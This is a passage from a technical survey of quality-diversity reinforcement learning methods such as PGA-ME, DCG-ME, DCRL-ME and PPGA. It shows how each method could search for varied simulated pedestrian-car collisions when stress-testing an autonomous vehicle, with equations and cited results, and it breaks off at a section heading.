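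On the walking tasks, elites improved with the critic also lose less of their recorded score in repeat episodes than elites produced by plain mutation.

### The pull toward one optimum

The walking tasks suit PGA-ME. A robot can walk fast with many different patterns of foot contact, so a step that increases speed often leaves the robot near its old cell or moves it to another useful one. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (Faldor and Flageat, 2023) describes a task where steps that increase reward do not have this effect. A robot earns more reward the less energy it uses, and the measure is its position at the end of the episode. The goal is an archive of low-energy ways to reach every point on the floor.

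A robot uses the least energy when it stands still. Suppose an elite walks 20 metres north. The critic's gradient reduces its torques, and after ten gradient steps the new policy walks only 15 metres. It uses less energy than its parent, but it now competes with an elite that already walks 15 metres and may use even less. If it loses, the archive discards it. The gradient has the same effect on every policy in the archive, whichever direction it walks in, so the gradient candidates gather around the starting point. The old elites stay in their cells, but half the episodes achieve little.

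Something similar can happen at the crossing. The adversary earns reward by getting closer to the car, and the critic discounts later rewards. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value. The critic therefore assigns the highest value to the quickest collision, although the archive gives every collision the same score of 10. Suppose the quickest collision comes from running out from behind the parked van as the car arrives. One elite may instead let the car slow down and then walk into its rear door, while another approaches from the opposite pavement. The gradient shifts the actions of both towards the dash from behind the van.

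The candidates that still hit the car then land in or near the cell for the van collision, which already holds a score of 10. They can only tie with its elite, so the archive rejects them. In a run of 5,000 episodes, about 2,200 go to gradient candidates, and in the worst case most of them would reproduce a single crash. A tester can check for this with little extra work by recording each gradient candidate's cell alongside its parent's. If candidates from many different parents keep landing in the same few cells, the critic is making them converge, and mutation should get a larger share of the episodes.

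Changing the discount factor or the objective might change where the policies converge, but with a single critic and a single greedy actor, they would still converge to one point. Faldor and Flageat address this by giving the critic a target behaviour as an extra input.

### A second critic for novelty

*Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Macé and colleagues, 2022) introduces QD-PG, which replaces random mutation with updates from two learned critics. One critic is trained on the task reward and the other on a reward for visiting unusual states. QD-PG uses each critic to update half of the candidates.

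The reward for novelty needs a *state descriptor* $\psi(s)$, a short list of numbers computed from a single state. For a robot in a maze, it can be the current position. QD-PG keeps a store of the descriptors of states visited so far, leaving out those that are nearly identical to one already there. The novelty reward at step $t$ is the total distance to the $J$ nearest entries:

$$r^D_t = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big\|\psi(s_t)-\psi(s_j)\big\|$$

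A state far from everything that earlier policies reached gets a high reward. The reward for the same state falls as the store fills up, so the algorithm recomputes it whenever it trains on an old transition. Pierrot and colleagues train both critics on data from all policies in the population instead of using a greedy actor, which they worried could get stuck in a dead end and skew the critic's estimates.

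The QD-PG experiments use three tasks with deceptive rewards, where following the reward directly leads to a dead end. In Point-Maze, a ball has to find the exit of a maze. Ant-Maze is the same kind of task for a four-legged robot, with episodes of 3,000 steps. In Ant-Trap, the robot must run forward as fast as possible but starts in front of a three-walled trap. The table gives the final results, where higher is better. The Ant-Maze score is the negative of the closest distance to the goal, and −10 or above counts as solved.

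| | Point-Maze | Ant-Maze | Ant-Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QD-PG | −24 | −1 | 1,540 |
| Task-reward gradient only | −128 | −59 | 1,139 |
| Novelty gradient only | −36 | −59 | 1,014 |
| One gradient for the sum of both rewards | −24 | −33 | 1,013 |
| PGA-ME | −126 | −18 | 1,455 |
| TD3 | −129 | −35 | 1,131 |

PGA-ME got stuck in the simplest maze almost exactly where TD3 did, but came within 6% of QD-PG in Ant-Trap. Adding the two rewards worked worse than alternating between them, probably because the two gradients often point in opposite directions and cancel out. The experiments used only five seeds, and QD-PG's results in Ant-Maze varied a lot because some runs were slow to start learning.

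QD-PG needed far fewer simulator steps than ME-ES, which had solved a similar maze by alternating between perturbation estimates for the objective and for novelty. QD-PG reached the goal in Ant-Maze after 84 million steps, or about 28,000 episodes, while ME-ES needed 24 billion steps, 286 times as many. Each episode gives QD-PG 3,000 transitions that it can learn from repeatedly, whereas ME-ES gets a single score.

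QD-PG works only if novelty from step to step accompanies novelty in the measures. This holds in a maze, because a robot that ends up in a new place must have passed through new places. It is harder to achieve when the measures are based on foot contact. Pierrot and colleagues tried QD-PG on the walking tasks of the PGA-ME study and could not find a suitable state descriptor. Nilsson and Cully had already tested QD-RL, an earlier algorithm built on the same idea, on four robots. They used the share of time so far spent in foot contact as the descriptor, and the algorithm failed on all four.

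The crossing resembles the walking tasks in this respect. The natural state descriptor would be the car's current speed and the direction from which the pedestrian is approaching it. A pedestrian could then earn novelty reward by walking around the car at a safe distance, passing through many angles in one episode, even though the archive records only the angle at closest approach. Rewarding novelty only near the moment of contact would fix the mismatch but leave few steps with any reward.

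Deception may also be milder at the crossing than in the mazes, where the robot loses reward for every step it spends far from the goal. The crossing adversary gets a reward for each new closest distance and no penalty for walking away, so waiting behind the van lowers its return only through the discount. A critic still cannot learn the value of waiting until some adversary has tried it and hit the car. In PGA-ME, that first success has to come from mutation or luck. A novelty critic is meant to take over this role, though Pierrot and colleagues suggest keeping mutation alongside it.

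### Dropping the critic to run faster

Critic training is slow because each step builds on the last. When a simulator runs thousands of episodes at once on a graphics processor (GPU), the search often has to wait for critic training to finish. Larger batches of episodes don't solve this. For a fixed number of episodes, the search then runs fewer rounds and trains the critic less in total, unless it trains for longer in each round.

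Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2025), in *Scaling Policy Gradient Quality-Diversity with Massive Parallelization via Behavioral Variations*, replace the critic and the greedy actor with a direct comparison between two episodes. Their algorithm, ASCII-ME, still makes half of its candidates by line mutation. For the other half, it takes an elite with weights $\theta$ and the recorded episode of another policy from the previous round. It feeds the states of that episode to the elite's network to find the actions $\tilde a_t$ the elite would have taken there, and compares them with the actions $a_t$ that the other policy took. The change in weights is

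$$\Delta\theta = \lambda \sum_t z_t\,(a_t-\tilde a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s_t), \qquad z_t = k_t\, c_t\,\big(G_t-\tilde G_t\big)$$

$G_t$ is the discounted reward that the other policy collected from step $t$ onwards, $\tilde G_t$ is the same sum from the elite's own recorded episode, and $\lambda$ sets the step size. Where the other policy did better, the elite's action moves towards the other policy's. The factor $k_t$ shrinks the change when the two actions are far apart, and $c_t$ shrinks it when the two policies were in different states at step $t$. The algorithm skips a step if the other policy did worse there and the actions differ a lot. The term $z_t\,(a_t-\tilde a_t)$ replaces $\nabla_a Q$ in the critic's formula.

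*Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues, 2024) describes DCRL-ME, a successor of PGA-ME whose critic takes a target behaviour as input. The ASCII-ME experiments covered five walking tasks, with 250 steps per episode, networks of 5,187 to 6,664 weights, and 20 seeds. On Hopper and Walker, after a million episodes, ASCII-ME's QD score was on average 25% higher than DCRL-ME's, and ASCII-ME finished about five times faster. It can build a full archive in under 250 seconds on one GPU.

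ASCII-ME did not have this advantage on every robot. On the task where Ant runs forward, both PGA-ME and DCRL-ME scored higher than ASCII-ME after the same number of episodes. Mitsides and colleagues think a critic estimates the value of actions more accurately than their comparison does, and that this matters more when there are many inputs and joints. On two tasks with the energy objective, where the measure is the robot's final position, ASCII-ME filled the archive and led for at least the first third of the running time, but DCRL-ME ended about 4% ahead. The full archive suggests that ASCII-ME avoids the tendency to stand still, perhaps because each elite moves towards a different policy from the previous round. A variant that drew the other policy from the archive did much worse, and in three of the five tasks it often added no solutions.

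Mitsides and colleagues also ran each method with batches of 256 to 8,192 episodes per round, keeping the total at a million. The QD scores of ASCII-ME and plain MAP-Elites varied by only 2% and 3% on average. PGA-ME's varied by 8% and DCRL-ME's by 13%, mostly falling as batches grew. Training the critic for more steps per round, or on more transitions per step, recovered some of the score but not the speed. For the main comparison, they chose each method's batch size to balance score against running time, and used 2,048 episodes per round for DCRL-ME. The gap would therefore be smaller than 25% for a tester who cares only about the number of episodes and can let the critic train slowly in small batches.

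Comparing episodes may also push an adversary's policy in the wrong direction. At step 50, a pedestrian who has already run up to the car has little reward left to collect, while one still waiting behind the van can collect nearly all of it. ASCII-ME would therefore favor waiting, and $c_t$, which never falls below 0.25, would only partly correct for the pedestrians' different positions. A critic avoids this problem because it predicts future reward from the state. Faster learning also helps little when the tester has 5,000 episodes or the victim itself is slow to run.

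## Aiming the critic's gradient at a chosen behaviour

A critic that learns only from reward moves every elite towards the same best behaviour, and the archive then rejects many of the candidates. Faldor and Flageat address this with DCG-ME (MAP-Elites with descriptor-conditioned gradients). It keeps the loop of PGA-ME, but its critic estimates the future reward of an action given that the whole episode produces a chosen behaviour. A gradient step can then improve an elite at the behaviour it already has.

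### Labelling transitions and conditioning the critic

The simulator returns an episode's measures only when the episode ends, so DCG-ME then attaches the achieved measure values, $b$, to every transition in the episode. If the pedestrian hits the car at 8.4 metres per second from an angle of 95 degrees, all 200 transitions carry this pair of numbers.

The critic takes a state, an action and a target behaviour $b'$, which is another list of measure values. Faldor and Flageat start from this definition:

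$$Q(s,a \mid b') = \begin{cases} Q(s,a) & \text{if } b = b' \\ 0 & \text{if } b \neq b' \end{cases}$$

An action keeps its normal value if the episode achieved the target and gets a value of zero otherwise. Zero works as a penalty because all the rewards in the experiments are positive.

A neural network computes a continuous function of its inputs, so it cannot reproduce a value that drops to zero at the slightest change in the target. Continuous measures also almost never match a target exactly, so nearly every target drawn at random would give the critic a training value of zero. An episode that missed the target speed by 0.1 metres per second would get the same zero as one that missed by 10, which provides no information about how to get closer.

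Faldor and Flageat replace the jump with a similarity between 0 and 1 that falls off smoothly with distance:

$$S(b,b') = e^{-\|b-b'\|/L}, \qquad Q(s,a \mid b') = S(b,b')\,Q(s,a)$$

The *length scale* $L$ sets how fast it falls. If $L$ is very large, every target counts as achieved and the method reduces to PGA-ME. A very small $L$ brings back the jump.

An episode has only one achieved behaviour, so $S$ is the same at all its steps. Multiplying the sum of future rewards by $S$ therefore equals multiplying each reward by $S$, and the critic's training target needs only a scaled reward and the extra input:

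$$y = S(b,b')\, r_t + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar w_i}\big(s_{t+1},\ \pi_{\bar\theta_g}(s_{t+1} \mid b') + \epsilon \ \big|\ b'\big)$$

The rest is TD3 as before, except that the greedy actor $\pi_{\theta_g}$ now also takes the target behaviour as an input.

### One transition with three targets

This example uses the earlier transition, in which the pedestrian reduces his closest distance from 4.0 to 3.7 metres and receives a reward of 0.3. Its episode ended at 8.4 metres per second and 95 degrees. Both measures are rescaled from 0 to 1, so one archive cell is 0.05 wide, and $L$ is 0.1. The next-state predictions are invented.

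| Target behaviour | Distance | Similarity | Scaled reward | Lower next-state prediction | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 m/s, 95° (achieved) | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 2.38 |
| 9.4 m/s, 95° (one cell away) | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 1.47 |
| 16.4 m/s, 203° (far away) | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first row gives the same number as PGA-ME. In the third row, the transition trains the critic to give this action almost no value for a fast collision from the other side. That value would rise if other episodes passed through a similar state and did end at 16.4 metres per second and 203 degrees, because the critic would then predict a higher value for the next state, and this transition would take on part of it.

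One stored transition can be reused this way for any number of targets without running more episodes. The choice of $L$ matters a lot, though. Faldor and Flageat used 0.008, and the 2024 follow-up by Faldor and colleagues used 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a target one crossing cell away would count for 0.2% with the first value and 61% with the second.

### One round of DCG-ME

Each round starts from an archive and a buffer of labelled transitions:

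1. Train the critics for 3,000 steps on random batches, and the greedy actor at every second step.
2. Create 128 candidates by line mutation.
3. Create 128 more by copying elites and moving each copy 150 steps along the critic's gradient, with the target behaviour fixed at the elite's own measures.
4. Run all 256 candidates, offer them to the archive, and store their transitions with the achieved behaviour as the target.
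5. Run the greedy actor for another 256 episodes, each with a target close to the measures of some elite. Store these transitions with both the target and the behaviour the actor really achieved. These episodes add nothing to the archive.

The gradient in step 3 is the deterministic policy gradient with one more input, where $b_\theta$ holds the elite's measures:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_s \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a Q_{w_1}(s,a \mid b_\theta)\Big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}$$

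The elite still takes only the state as input. At the crossing, suppose the rear-door collision happens at 3 metres per second and 180 degrees, and the dash from behind the van ends at 14 metres per second and 90 degrees. With $L$ = 0.1, the dash keeps only about 0.2% of its reward when the target is the rear-door collision, so the critic's gradient does little to turn the dash into that collision.

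Step 5 uses half of the round's episodes. Without it, though, every stored transition would come from an episode that hit its target by definition, so the critic would have no misses to learn from. The actor would also learn only from other policies' episodes, with no data on what its own actions lead to, which is known to make this kind of training unstable.

### Results on four walking tasks

Faldor and Flageat tested DCG-ME on four tasks with simulated robots and no adversary, with 20 runs per task and a million episodes per run. In three of the tasks, a robot has to reach points across the floor using little energy, the kind of task where the plain critic's candidates cluster around the starting point. These three use a four-legged Ant, the same Ant in front of a trap, and a six-legged robot. In the fourth, the two-legged Walker has to walk forward with many patterns of foot contact,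 a task that already suited PGA-ME.

DCG-ME's QD score was on average 82% higher than PGA-ME's across the four tasks. It was significantly higher than every competitor's on both Ant tasks, but about the same as PGA-ME's on the six-legged robot and Walker. If the scores on those two were exactly equal, the gain on the Ant tasks would average about 164%. Faldor and Flageat had expected no gain on Walker, and they suspect that the six-legged robot, with 18 joints to control, is a harder task. DCG-ME's coverage was significantly higher than every competitor's on all four tasks.

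The trap was meant to be difficult for this critic. The similarity function treats two points on either side of the trap's wall as near neighbours because their measures are close, but reaching them takes very different routes. DCG-ME still did well there. The parked van at the crossing creates the same kind of break between nearby angles.

Three ablations removed parts of the method:

- Without the actor's own episodes, and so without any missed targets, the QD score fell significantly on all three floor-reaching tasks.
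- With missed targets made up by drawing targets at random, but still no actor episodes, the result on the two Ant tasks lay between the first ablation and the full method. On the six-legged robot it matched the full method.
- With an ordinary actor that takes no target, the score again fell on all three floor-reaching tasks.

None of the three made a difference on Walker. A tester whose failures are easy to improve without leaving their cells could therefore skip all three and use PGA-ME.

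### One policy for the whole archive

Critic training produces the greedy actor as a by-product, and at the end of the run this actor can target any behaviour in the archive. To test this, Faldor and Flageat gave the actor each elite's measures as a target and summed the objective values it achieved. They also measured the average distance between the resulting behaviour and the target. For the archive, they re-ran each elite and compared its new measures with the stored ones.

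| | Ant | Ant with trap | Six-legged robot | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QD score, archive | 870,000 | 720,000 | 650,000 | 980,000 |
| QD score, single policy | 830,000 | 700,000 | 96,000 | 520,000 |
| Distance from target, archive | 4.04 | 3.44 | 0.078 | 0.12 |
| Distance from target, single policy | 6.25 | 5.8 | 1.39 | 0.27 |

The distances are in different units, so they can be compared only within a column. On the two Ant tasks, the single policy comes close to the archive, and its miss of 6.25 is less than 8% of the floor's diagonal. On the six-legged robot, it loses 85% of the QD score and its miss is 18 times as large as the archive's.

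The single policy's QD score needs to be read alongside the distances between the requested and achieved behaviours. It sums the actor's scores for all targets, whether or not the actor reached them, and on the floor-reaching tasks a robot that ignores the target and stands still scores very well. The Ant result is convincing only because the distances are also small.

Such a policy would give a tester a compact way to hand over the findings. A developer could request a collision at 12 metres per second from the left without searching through hundreds of stored networks. Some attackers of language models similarly take a requested type of attack as input. A developer could also request behaviours from cells that the archive never filled, which Faldor and Flageat leave to future work.

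### Putting the actor into the archive

DCRL-ME, the extension by Faldor and colleagues, eliminates the 256 extra episodes by using the actor to produce candidates. Each round, it draws 64 target behaviours at random from the whole measure space and turns the actor into 64 ordinary policies, one for each target. Of the other 192 candidates, 128 come from line mutations and 64 from gradient steps.

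The conversion is exact. In the actor's first layer, a hidden unit adds up the weighted state inputs, the weighted target inputs and a constant. Once the target is fixed, its weighted inputs are a constant too, so the algorithm adds them to the existing one:

$$s^\top W_1 + \big(b'^\top W_2 + c\big)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the first-layer weights for the state and the target, and $c$ is the layer's constant. At the crossing, an actor with 34 inputs (32 for the state and two for the target) becomes a policy with 32 inputs and the usual 20,994 weights. This only requires the actor's hidden layers to be as wide as those of the archived policies.

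Each of these policies has a target behaviour and achieves some behaviour when it runs, so it supplies the records that DCG-ME spent extra evaluations to collect in step 5. Gradient candidates supply them too, because DCRL-ME records the parent's measures as the candidate's target. If a candidate has drifted to another cell, the critic trains on the difference between the target and the behaviour achieved.

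The experiments covered seven walking tasks, including two with a humanoid whose policy has 50,193 weights, again with 20 runs of a million episodes. DCRL-ME matched or beat every competitor on QD score and coverage in all seven tasks. It beat DCG-ME significantly on six and matched it on the seventh, in which Ant runs forward. PGA-ME still found a better single gait than DCRL-ME on that task and on Half-Cheetah, so the plain critic remains the better tool when a tester wants only the worst failure.

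Faldor and colleagues also added up how much each source of candidates improved the archive. Line mutation is the same operator in PGA-ME and DCRL-ME, but it improved the archive more in DCRL-ME, probably because it started from better elites. On the humanoid, the policies made from the actor seemed essential.

In this study the actor came closer to replacing the archive. Over 512 repeat episodes per target, its QD score was similar to the archive's on most tasks. It was clearly worse only when Ant ran forward, the one task with four measures instead of two. On the forward-walking tasks, it hit its targets slightly less precisely than the archive did.

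### Separate critics instead of a target

Another way to keep a shared critic from pulling every elite to one place is to give each archive entry its own critic. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive in which each entry stores a *branch*, made up of a policy, a mask that switches off some of the policy's hidden units, a critic, and the transitions used to train that critic. The mask limits what the policy can represent, so different branches visit different states, their critics learn from different data, and their gradients point in different directions under the same reward.

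In each of 15 rounds, the method picks up to ten branches from different parts of the archive and trains each for 20,000 TD3 steps on its own transitions. A new branch can enter the archive because it behaves differently, has a different share of its weights switched off, or has a critic with a different spread of values. The last two criteria are useful to a tester only for finding different failures, since two adversaries of different sizes that cause the same crash count as one finding.

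The experiments used four simulated robots, with five runs each and a budget of one million environment steps. To compare the methods fairly, Zuo and colleagues sorted all final policies into the same grid of speed and foot contact. The branches filled 16% to 31% of the grid, depending on the robot, and the best competitor on each robot filled 14% to 25%. On Hopper, the branches had a QD score of 362,000, and the next best method reached 203,000. The branches' score fell to 144,000 when they all shared one critic, to 163,000 without masks, and to 257,000 with private critics that drew on a common pool of transitions. These ablations covered only Hopper.

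These results need an independent check. They include a comparison with PGA-ME but not with DCG-ME or DCRL-ME, so they don't show whether separate critics beat a critic given a target behaviour. The results table lists the same best return for PGA-ME, 2,574.1 ± 141.47, on two different robots, which looks like a copying error.

On an adversarial task, separate critics have the advantage that the sign of the rewards doesn't matter, because they need no target and no similarity. But they divide the data between branches. Each branch can store 100,000 transitions of its own, or 500 episodes of the crossing, so a budget of 5,000 episodes would fill the stores of only ten branches without overlap.

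### What has to hold for an adversary

All of these experiments taught robots to move, and none trained an adversary against a fixed victim. Whether the method carries over to that setting depends on three conditions.

**Rewards must not be negative.** Scaling a reward towards zero is a penalty only if zero is the worst outcome. If a tester rewards the adversary with the negative of the victim's reward, and this comes to −0.1 per step, an episode that hits its target totals −20 over 200 steps, while one that misses it by far totals almost 0. The gradient would then lead away from the target. The closest-distance reward for the crossing is safe because it is never below zero. For other rewards, adding a constant fixes the sign but can create another problem. If a collision ends the episode, a bonus of 0.1 per step means that an adversary that hits the car at step 100 loses 10 points of bonus,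 as much as it gains from the collision. Running the simulation to its full length would avoid this.

Every episode must end with a value for each measure, so near misses are recorded at the point of closest approach. Impact speed can be used even though it is unknown until the last moment, which was an obstacle for QD-PG and for critics of the measures. Distances between angles must again be measured around the circle. Both studies acknowledge a weakness. The scaled reward at a step depends on how the entire episode turns out, but the critic receives only the current state and action. Two episodes may be identical up to step 20 and then end with impact speeds of 8 and 15 metres per second because the car braked at different moments. For the same target, the critic gets a high value from one and a low value from the other, and it can only learn the average. Its predictions become less precise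 the more the victim's behaviour depends on chance.

**The critic can learn what leads to a behaviour only from episodes that came close to it.** If 5,000 episodes were spread evenly over the crossing's two measures, about 160 would fall within 0.1 of any given target, but only one within 0.008, so a short run needs the larger length scale. Real episodes are spread unevenly, and if no adversary has yet hit the car at high speed, the critic's values for fast collisions are guesses based on slower ones. The budget also limits training. After 500 random networks, DCRL-ME would get about 17 rounds of 256 episodes, compared with roughly 3,900 in the walking experiments.

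In a recent test by another group, DCRL-ME failed on tasks that don't meet the third condition. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) used it as a baseline, with 200,000 episodes per run. On Walker and Half-Cheetah it was only modestly behind the paper's own method. In a maze for the four-legged robot and on a task where a robot arm has to move a cube, DCRL-ME and every other method that searched over network weights ended with a QD score near zero. Rewards in those two tasks are sparse or deceptive, and a target behaviour doesn't help a critic trained on almost no successes. An adversary has the same problem when its victim almost never fails.

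Their own method first trains one network on recorded movements, without any rewards, so that each list of 50 numbers makes it behave differently. It then searches over these lists instead of the network's weights, and it kept working on the hard tasks. Having only 50 parameters would also suit perturbation estimates, since an estimate from 100 episodes would have a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the true gradient in the linear case. Before starting, a tester would need varied recordings of how pedestrians can move, and Bendib and colleagues found that recordings of random exploration work better than recordings of experts. The trained network stays fixed during the search, so the adversary could only make movements that the network can already produce.

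## Getting the gradients from PPO in parallel simulators

PGA-ME and its successors save simulator runs by reusing stored transitions, but when a simulator runs thousands of episodes at once, training the critic is often the slower step. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) describe PPGA in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*. PPGA collects fresh data for every gradient and then discards it. It keeps the search point and branching of CMA-MEGA but takes all its gradients from PPO, so it needs neither perturbed copies nor a replay buffer.

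### PPO's clipped update

PPO learns *on-policy*, meaning each update uses only data from the policy it is currently improving. As introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), it alternates between running the policy in many copies of the simulator, each for a fixed number of steps, and making several passes over the resulting batch of data to improve the policy.

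The policy acts partly at random. Its network outputs the centre of a Gaussian for each action, and a separate learned number sets the spread. A second network, the value function $V(s)$, predicts the total future reward from a state. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between what followed it and this prediction:

$$\hat A_t = \Big(\sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i\Big) + \gamma^{\,T-t}\, V(s_T) - V(s_t)$$

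$T$ is the last step in the batch, and the value function stands in for everything after it. A positive advantage means that the action turned out better than expected, so PPO makes it more likely. Repeated updates on the same batch can carry the policy so far from the one that collected the data that the advantages no longer apply. PPO limits this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between the action's probability under the new policy and under the old one:

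$$L = \text{average of } \min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 2.1 for the pedestrian's state and stepping forward leads to a return of 2.4, so the advantage is 0.3. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the term for this action grows from 0.30 to 0.36 as the ratio rises from 1 to 1.2. Beyond that it stays constant, so its gradient no longer pushes the policy to make the action more likely. If the advantage were −0.3 and other updates had raised the ratio to 1.5, the minimum would be the full penalty of −0.45.

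Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the update on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. The version that clipped with $\epsilon$ = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version without any limit averaged −0.39, because on one robot the policy ended up much worse than random.

PPO computes the advantage largely from rewards that the adversary collected. A driver with memory, whose next move depends on information missing from the pedestrian's inputs, should therefore cause smaller errors in PPO than in TD3, which builds its targets one step at a time.

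### One round of PPGA

PPGA holds one search policy and a Gaussian over coefficients, one for the objective and one for each measure. A round has seven steps:

1. Copy the search policy once for the objective and once for each measure, and give each copy its own value function.
2. Train each copy with PPO for $N_1$ iterations on its own reward. The copies train side by side in one large batch.
3. Subtract the search policy's weights from each trained copy's weights and rescale the difference to length 1. These differences serve as the gradients.
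4. Draw 300 lists of coefficients and create a branch from each, as in CMA-MEGA. Run every branch for ten episodes and offer it to the archive with its average objective and measures.
5. Rank the branches by how much they improved the archive and shift the Gaussian towards the best.
6. Train the search policy itself with PPO for $N_2$ iterations, on a reward that combines the objective and the measures in the proportions of the Gaussian's new mean.
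7. If no branch entered the archive, reset the Gaussian and continue from a random elite.

Batra and colleagues set both $N_1$ and $N_2$ to 10. Each iteration splits its batch into eight parts and goes through all of them four times, so a copy receives 320 small updates before the subtraction in step 3. As a toy example, if training on the objective moves a policy's two weights from (0.50, −0.20) to (0.53, −0.16), the difference is (0.03, 0.04), and rescaling it gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

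This direction points to where 320 updates led, so it reflects more of the landscape than the gradient at the starting point does. A branch lies on the straight line to that endpoint, or on a mixture of several such lines, but the training path may have curved. Only running episodes with the branch itself can therefore show whether it performs well.

PPGA also uses CMA-MAE's archive rule, which gradually raises the score needed to enter a cell. This could help at the crossing, where every collision scores 10. With a starting threshold of 0 and an archive learning rate of 0.1, the first collision in a cell raises the threshold to 1, the second to 1.9 and the third to 2.71. Further collisions in that cell still count as improvements in the ranking, though each improvement is smaller than the last. In an ordinary archive, they would tie with the elite and not count as improvements.

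### Per-step stand-ins for measures

PPO needs a reward at every step, which the foot-contact measures do not provide, so Tjanaka and colleagues had estimated their gradients by perturbation. PPGA instead rewards each copy with a *Markovian measure proxy*, a signal that depends only on the current state and tends to rise with the real measure. For foot contact, the signal is 1 when the foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. It omits the division by episode length, which cannot be computed from a single step. The archive still sorts every branch by its real measures, so an imperfect proxy wastes branches but does not misplace them in the archive.

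A stand-in for impact speed at the crossing is harder to design. The obvious signal is the car's speed at every step when it is within three metres of the pedestrian, but its sum measures the distance driven in that zone, so training on it would teach nothing about speed. Suppose the car drives six metres through the zone. At 6 metres per second that takes 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the signal adds up to 20 × 6 = 120. At 12 metres per second it takes 10 steps, and the total is again 120.

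A better signal multiplies the car's speed $v_t$ by the adversary's existing reward $r_t$, the distance by which it has just beaten its own closest approach:

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} v_t\, r_t & \text{if the car is within three metres} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the car hits the pedestrian, the last three metres contribute 3 × 6 = 18 at the lower speed and 3 × 12 = 36 at the higher one. A pedestrian who jogs beside a slow car earns nothing extra, because he closes no distance. The signal is imperfect, because a car that brakes hard in the last metre hits at a lower speed than the total suggests. But a near miss earns less than a hit at the same speed, so raising the signal also raises the objective.

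The impact angle needs two signals because its value jumps from 359 degrees to 1 degree. *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the cosine and sine of the direction a robot's torso faces, and the same works here. Each signal would be multiplied by $r_t$ close to the car, and PPGA would train four copies instead of three.

A tester can check a stand-in without running more simulations by computing its total for each of the 5,000 episodes of the first run and comparing these totals with the measured impact speeds. A strong correlation is encouraging but not conclusive, because PPO may raise the signal through behaviour that did not appear in any earlier episode.

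A stand-in for a measure only has to increase when the measure does. This is a weaker requirement than the one for a state descriptor, which Pierrot and colleagues could not find for the walking tasks.

Some measures have no stand-in. The hardest braking in an episode does have one, since the tester can reward each new maximum and give the network the maximum so far as an input. Regret has none because it compares two separate runs. A label that a person or a classifier assigns after watching the whole episode, such as whether the driver saw the pedestrian too late or misjudged his speed, also has none. Perturbation can still estimate the gradient of a numerical measure like regret, but a label with no natural order has no gradient to estimate.

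Wan and colleagues use such whole-episode information by adding a fixed bonus $q$ to the reward of every step in an episode that ends in an empty cell. Once a solution fills the cell, episodes that end there no longer receive the bonus. PPO then makes the actions that led to new cells more likely, although the bonus doesn't distinguish the actions that mattered from the rest. Computing the bonus requires only the cell where the episode ended, so it would also work for labels.

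They developed the bonus for learning from demonstrations and then added it to ordinary PPGA on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. Coverage rose from about 60% to nearly 100%, and the QD score improved significantly. They argue that PPGA often gets stuck in one region because the archive improvement that steers it depends mostly on the objective. The gain varies with the task. In the version that learns from demonstrations, the bonus raised coverage from 53% to 96% on Humanoid with a measure of torso direction, but only from 76% to 77% on the four-legged Ant.

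The size of the bonus must be chosen carefully in an adversarial task. Wan and colleagues found that $q$ = 2 worked best of the values they tried, but their robots earn several points per step. Over the 200 steps of a crossing episode, a bonus of 2 adds up to 400, while the closest-distance reward totals at most the initial distance, perhaps 50 metres. The bonus would therefore encourage the adversary to reach a new cell even with a harmless near miss.

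### xNES and walking the search policy

Batra and colleagues first adapted the coefficients with CMA-ES, the method behind CMA-ME and CMA-MEGA, and training diverged every time. CMA-ES was known to work poorly on the thousands of weights in a network, but here it had only three to five coefficients to adapt. Batra and colleagues suspect that its step-size rule is the cause. CMA-ES takes larger steps when successive updates point the same way, which works if the objective is fixed and the noise is modest, but in a quality-diversity search the objective keeps changing. If three rounds in a row favor higher impact speeds, CMA-ES starts taking larger steps in that direction just as the cells for those speeds fill up and stop yielding improvement.

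They replaced CMA-ES with xNES, which makes the same kind of update but keeps no record of past steps, and the divergence stopped. This is the only comparison between the two, because the CMA-ES runs were too unstable to plot, and the explanation for the divergence remains a hypothesis.

CMA-MEGA moves its search point once per round, by a weighted average of the steps that led to the best branches. That average is accurate only near the starting point, so the search can't follow it any further. The point often lands close to its old cell, the next branches fall into cells that are already full, and the search restarts before it has exhausted a good region. PPGA's step 6 replaces this single step with ordinary PPO training on a combined reward:

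$$r^{\text{walk}}_t = c_0\, r_t + \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, \delta_{j,t}$$

Here $c$ is the new mean of the Gaussian. PPO keeps $c$ fixed for all $N_2$ iterations and recomputes the gradient at each one. Batra and colleagues call this *walking* the search policy. On Humanoid, it did much better than the single step.

A new signal with large raw values can dominate the combined reward. In the branches, a coefficient is a distance along a direction of length 1, but in the walk it multiplies a raw reward. Suppose the new mean coefficients are 0.26 for the objective and −0.08 for impact speed, which should produce a closer approach at slightly lower speed. A car at 12 metres per second closes 0.6 metres per step, so the objective term adds 0.16 to the reward. The speed signal is 7.2, so its term subtracts 0.58, and the pedestrian would learn to avoid the car. If speeds are rescaled to run from 0 to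 1, the speed term subtracts only 0.03.

### Results on four walking tasks

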